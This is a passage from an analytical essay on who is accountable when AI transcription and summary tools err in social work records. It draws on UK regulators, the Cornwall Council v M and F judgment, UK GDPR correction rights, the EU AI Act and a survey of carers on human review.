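In May 2026, the regulator, Social Work England, held a roundtable with social workers, academics, people with lived experience and organisations including the British Association of Social Workers. According to *Exploring AI in social work practice* (Social Work England, 2026), participants debated whether prescriptive guidance might contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. Some preferred broad principles, which would also date less quickly. But broad principles leave social workers to decide what an adequate check involves, and they already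 disagree about that. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that the Ada Lovelace Institute found wide variation in views on who is responsible for oversight.

The case for holding the employer responsible starts from how little the worker controls. Her employer chose the tool, set her caseload and decided how long to keep the recording, while the supplier chose the model and wrote its instructions. She can't work out a tool's omission rate from the few drafts she sees. CASCAIDr points out that human review takes up scarce staff time, so overloaded staff will predictably be tempted to skim.

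Many workers have also had little preparation. Of the 155 social workers who completed the survey behind the regulator's summary, 24% said they had used generative AI without direction from their employer. Among those who had graduated in the past five years, 86% had received no specific preparation for using AI in practice. CQC, the inspectorate for adult care in England, acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that staff may lack the training to check outputs and that liability can be unclear when things go wrong. Smaller employers may struggle to provide better tools. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* found that many care providers cannot afford customised ones.

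Professional Social Work Magazine, published by the British Association of Social Workers, reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for a tool's mistakes, and that employers and policymakers were leaving them to manage the risks alone. The institute wants regulators, councils and sector bodies to produce guidance that clearly sets out who is accountable.

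It would be fairest to hold people and organisations responsible for what they can control. A worker who approves a summary containing an invented disclosure from a conversation she attended is at fault because she could have caught the error. If a manager relies on a summary of six years of notes that omits a bruise, and nobody gave her time to read the file, most of the fault is her employer's. If a supplier changes its model without telling the council and the tool begins to omit more concerns, the supplier should be held responsible. Councils could write this into contracts by requiring suppliers to give notice of model changes and publish omission rates.

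How employers assign blame also affects which errors they find out about. SSSC tells workers to report inaccuracies to their manager straight away. A worker who discovers an error in a note she has already approved must admit her own lapse to report it, and she may keep quiet if she expects to be disciplined.

### When a court doubted an AI-written report

The recent family case *Cornwall Council v M and F* shows how an unchecked AI output can damage a practitioner's evidence. The council was seeking care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote several expert reports. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes what went wrong in its account of the judgment, *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026).

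The expert did not disclose her use of AI in the original report. She later said that she had used Microsoft Copilot to organise information and help with drafting, and that she had reviewed and verified all the content. But two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafting, including one that described a version as shorter and more likely to withstand cross-examination. In oral evidence, she said that AI had generated all of one report from her notes, although she maintained that the opinions were hers.

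The Family Court distinguished low-risk uses of AI, such as transcription and help with spelling, from high-risk uses that need more oversight and verification. It recognised that the line between AI helping with presentation and AI writing the report could be hard to draw, but was concerned that a witness had crossed it by generating an entire report from notes. Her evidence also lacked rigour and clarity, and the court gave it no significant weight.

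This partly answers Bruff's question about how courts should treat AI-generated records. The law firm expects the approach to apply more widely, but the judgment concerned an expert witness, not a council's routine case notes. The expert's assurance that she had verified everything did not save the report, which should worry councils that rely on a worker's signature. The errors were also obvious, whereas a fact dropped from her notes would have been harder to notice.

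The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has since recommended that experts declare any use of AI that generates or influences the substance of a report. A judge would know from the declaration to examine the report more closely, but would not know what it had left out.

### Accuracy and the right to correct a record

Data-protection law makes the organisation responsible for accuracy. Under the UK GDPR, the council is normally the "controller" of its case records, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. It must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and be able to show that it complies. Victoria's privacy law also places its duties on organisations, and OVIC made its findings against the department.

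The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". "Suffers from depression" clearly meets this definition if the mother recovered years ago. An omission is harder to fit within it, because every sentence in the 40-word summary of Ellie's file is true. Someone could argue that the summary is misleading as a whole, but the council could reply that the bruise is still in its records.

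People have a right to have inaccurate data corrected and, depending on the purpose of the record, to have incomplete data completed. They can complete a record by adding a statement of their own. The council must then tell everyone it shared the data with about the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For Ellie's family, that would include the school and the other agencies at the conference.

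Councils can usually keep a professional's opinion on file even if the person it describes disagrees with it, as long as the record makes clear that it is an opinion and whose it is. They have a weaker case for keeping a claim that looks like a professional opinion only because a model removed the words "her grandmother told the school".

The right to correction helps more with overstatements than with omissions, because it depends on someone having a reason to complain. Ellie's mother has good reason to dispute a false history of domestic abuse. But Ellie, who is six, is too young to complain that the summary left out her silence, and her stepfather is unlikely to.

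A correction can also come too late. A council normally has a month to respond to a request for correction, and can take up to two months longer if the request is complex. Under statutory guidance in England, the first child protection conference should take place within 15 working days of the discussion at which agencies decide to start enquiries. A mother could therefore ask for a correction on the first day, get a reply within the legal deadline and still find that the conference had used the false claim. The law lets her ask the council to restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks their accuracy, but there are exceptions, including for protecting another person's rights.

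People also need to know that the record exists and that software helped to write it. Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI is being used in social services* that people who use these services must know that they may be subject to AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes in the Professional Social Work Magazine report that records help people understand important events in their lives and seek redress. Participants at the regulator's roundtable feared that a tool that misrepresents someone could widen the power imbalance between that person and the social worker.

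A worker could catch misattributed remarks and old problems described as current more quickly by going through the main points with the family before approving the note. She would have to hold some things back, since telling Ellie's stepfather that the file mentions Ellie's silence could put Ellie at risk. A council can legally withhold social-work records if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm.

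### Why an approved summary may not count as an automated decision

UK law gives people extra protection when a significant decision about them is made without meaningful human involvement. Under these rules, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person, so starting care proceedings would probably qualify.

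An AI case summary will usually fall outside these rules because it only informs a decision that a manager makes. Her involvement might not be meaningful if she merely clicked "approve" on whatever the tool suggested. But if she reads the 40-word summary carefully, thinks about it and closes the case, she has exercised real judgement, even though the missing bruise determined the result. The rules depend on whether a person took part in the decision and do not directly address whether that person had the facts they needed.

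The EU's top court took a broader view of what counts as a decision in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. UK courts may consider that ruling but do not have to follow it. A summary is also less like a decision than a score is, because it does not point to a single outcome. A summary that ended "no further action needed" would be easier to challenge using the *SCHUFA* reasoning.

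### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it, particularly when the systems provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

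The Act does not govern an English council's use of a tool in England, although a supplier that also sells in the EU would have to comply there. Even in the EU, many summary tools may not be subject to these duties. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. That could include a tool that helps decide how much home care someone gets, but the list does not obviously cover child protection enquiries.

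The Act also makes an exception for a system that performs only a preparatory task for an assessment, provided it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence the decision. Its introductory text gives file-handling functions such as indexing, searching and processing speech as examples. A supplier could argue that a transcription tool does little more than this. The argument is weaker for the summary, because choosing which facts a manager reads can materially influence her decision. The exception never covers systems that profile people, which includes automated evaluation of someone's health or behaviour.

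These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### What carers think of human review

Guidance and law both rely heavily on human review, and carers' views of whether an AI note-taker is fair also depend heavily on it. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed answers from the 1,102 who passed an attention check. All of them read about Alex, a fictional person with mobility problems who becomes tearful during an hour-long needs assessment at home.

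The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three endings. In the first, the social worker typed notes throughout. In the other two, software recorded the conversation and generated a summary, which the social worker either checked and corrected or used without checking. Participants then rated the fairness of the process. The scores below are the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed:

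| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Alex express themselves | 72.7 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

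Carers thought a checked AI summary was about as good a basis for a fair decision as typed notes, and an unchecked one was much worse. But even with a check, they rated the AI process significantly lower than typed notes for privacy and for treating Alex as a person. A more careful check would probably not change their view of privacy, because the software would still have recorded the conversation.

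Half the participants cared for someone who had received a needs assessment, and 10% had received one themselves, so many knew the system. Meers and colleagues do not claim the sample is representative. Parents facing a child protection enquiry have more to lose than Alex and might answer differently. Some of the low scores in the last column may also reflect disapproval of a social worker who doesn't check her work.

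Nobody in the experiment saw a summary, so it measured how fair a check seems, not how many errors a check finds. In the story given to participants, the social worker reviewed the summary to make sure it reflected the conversation and corrected it where necessary. If a council promises families the same check but gives its staff only two minutes to do it, it is relying on families to trust a check that staff don't have time to do properly.
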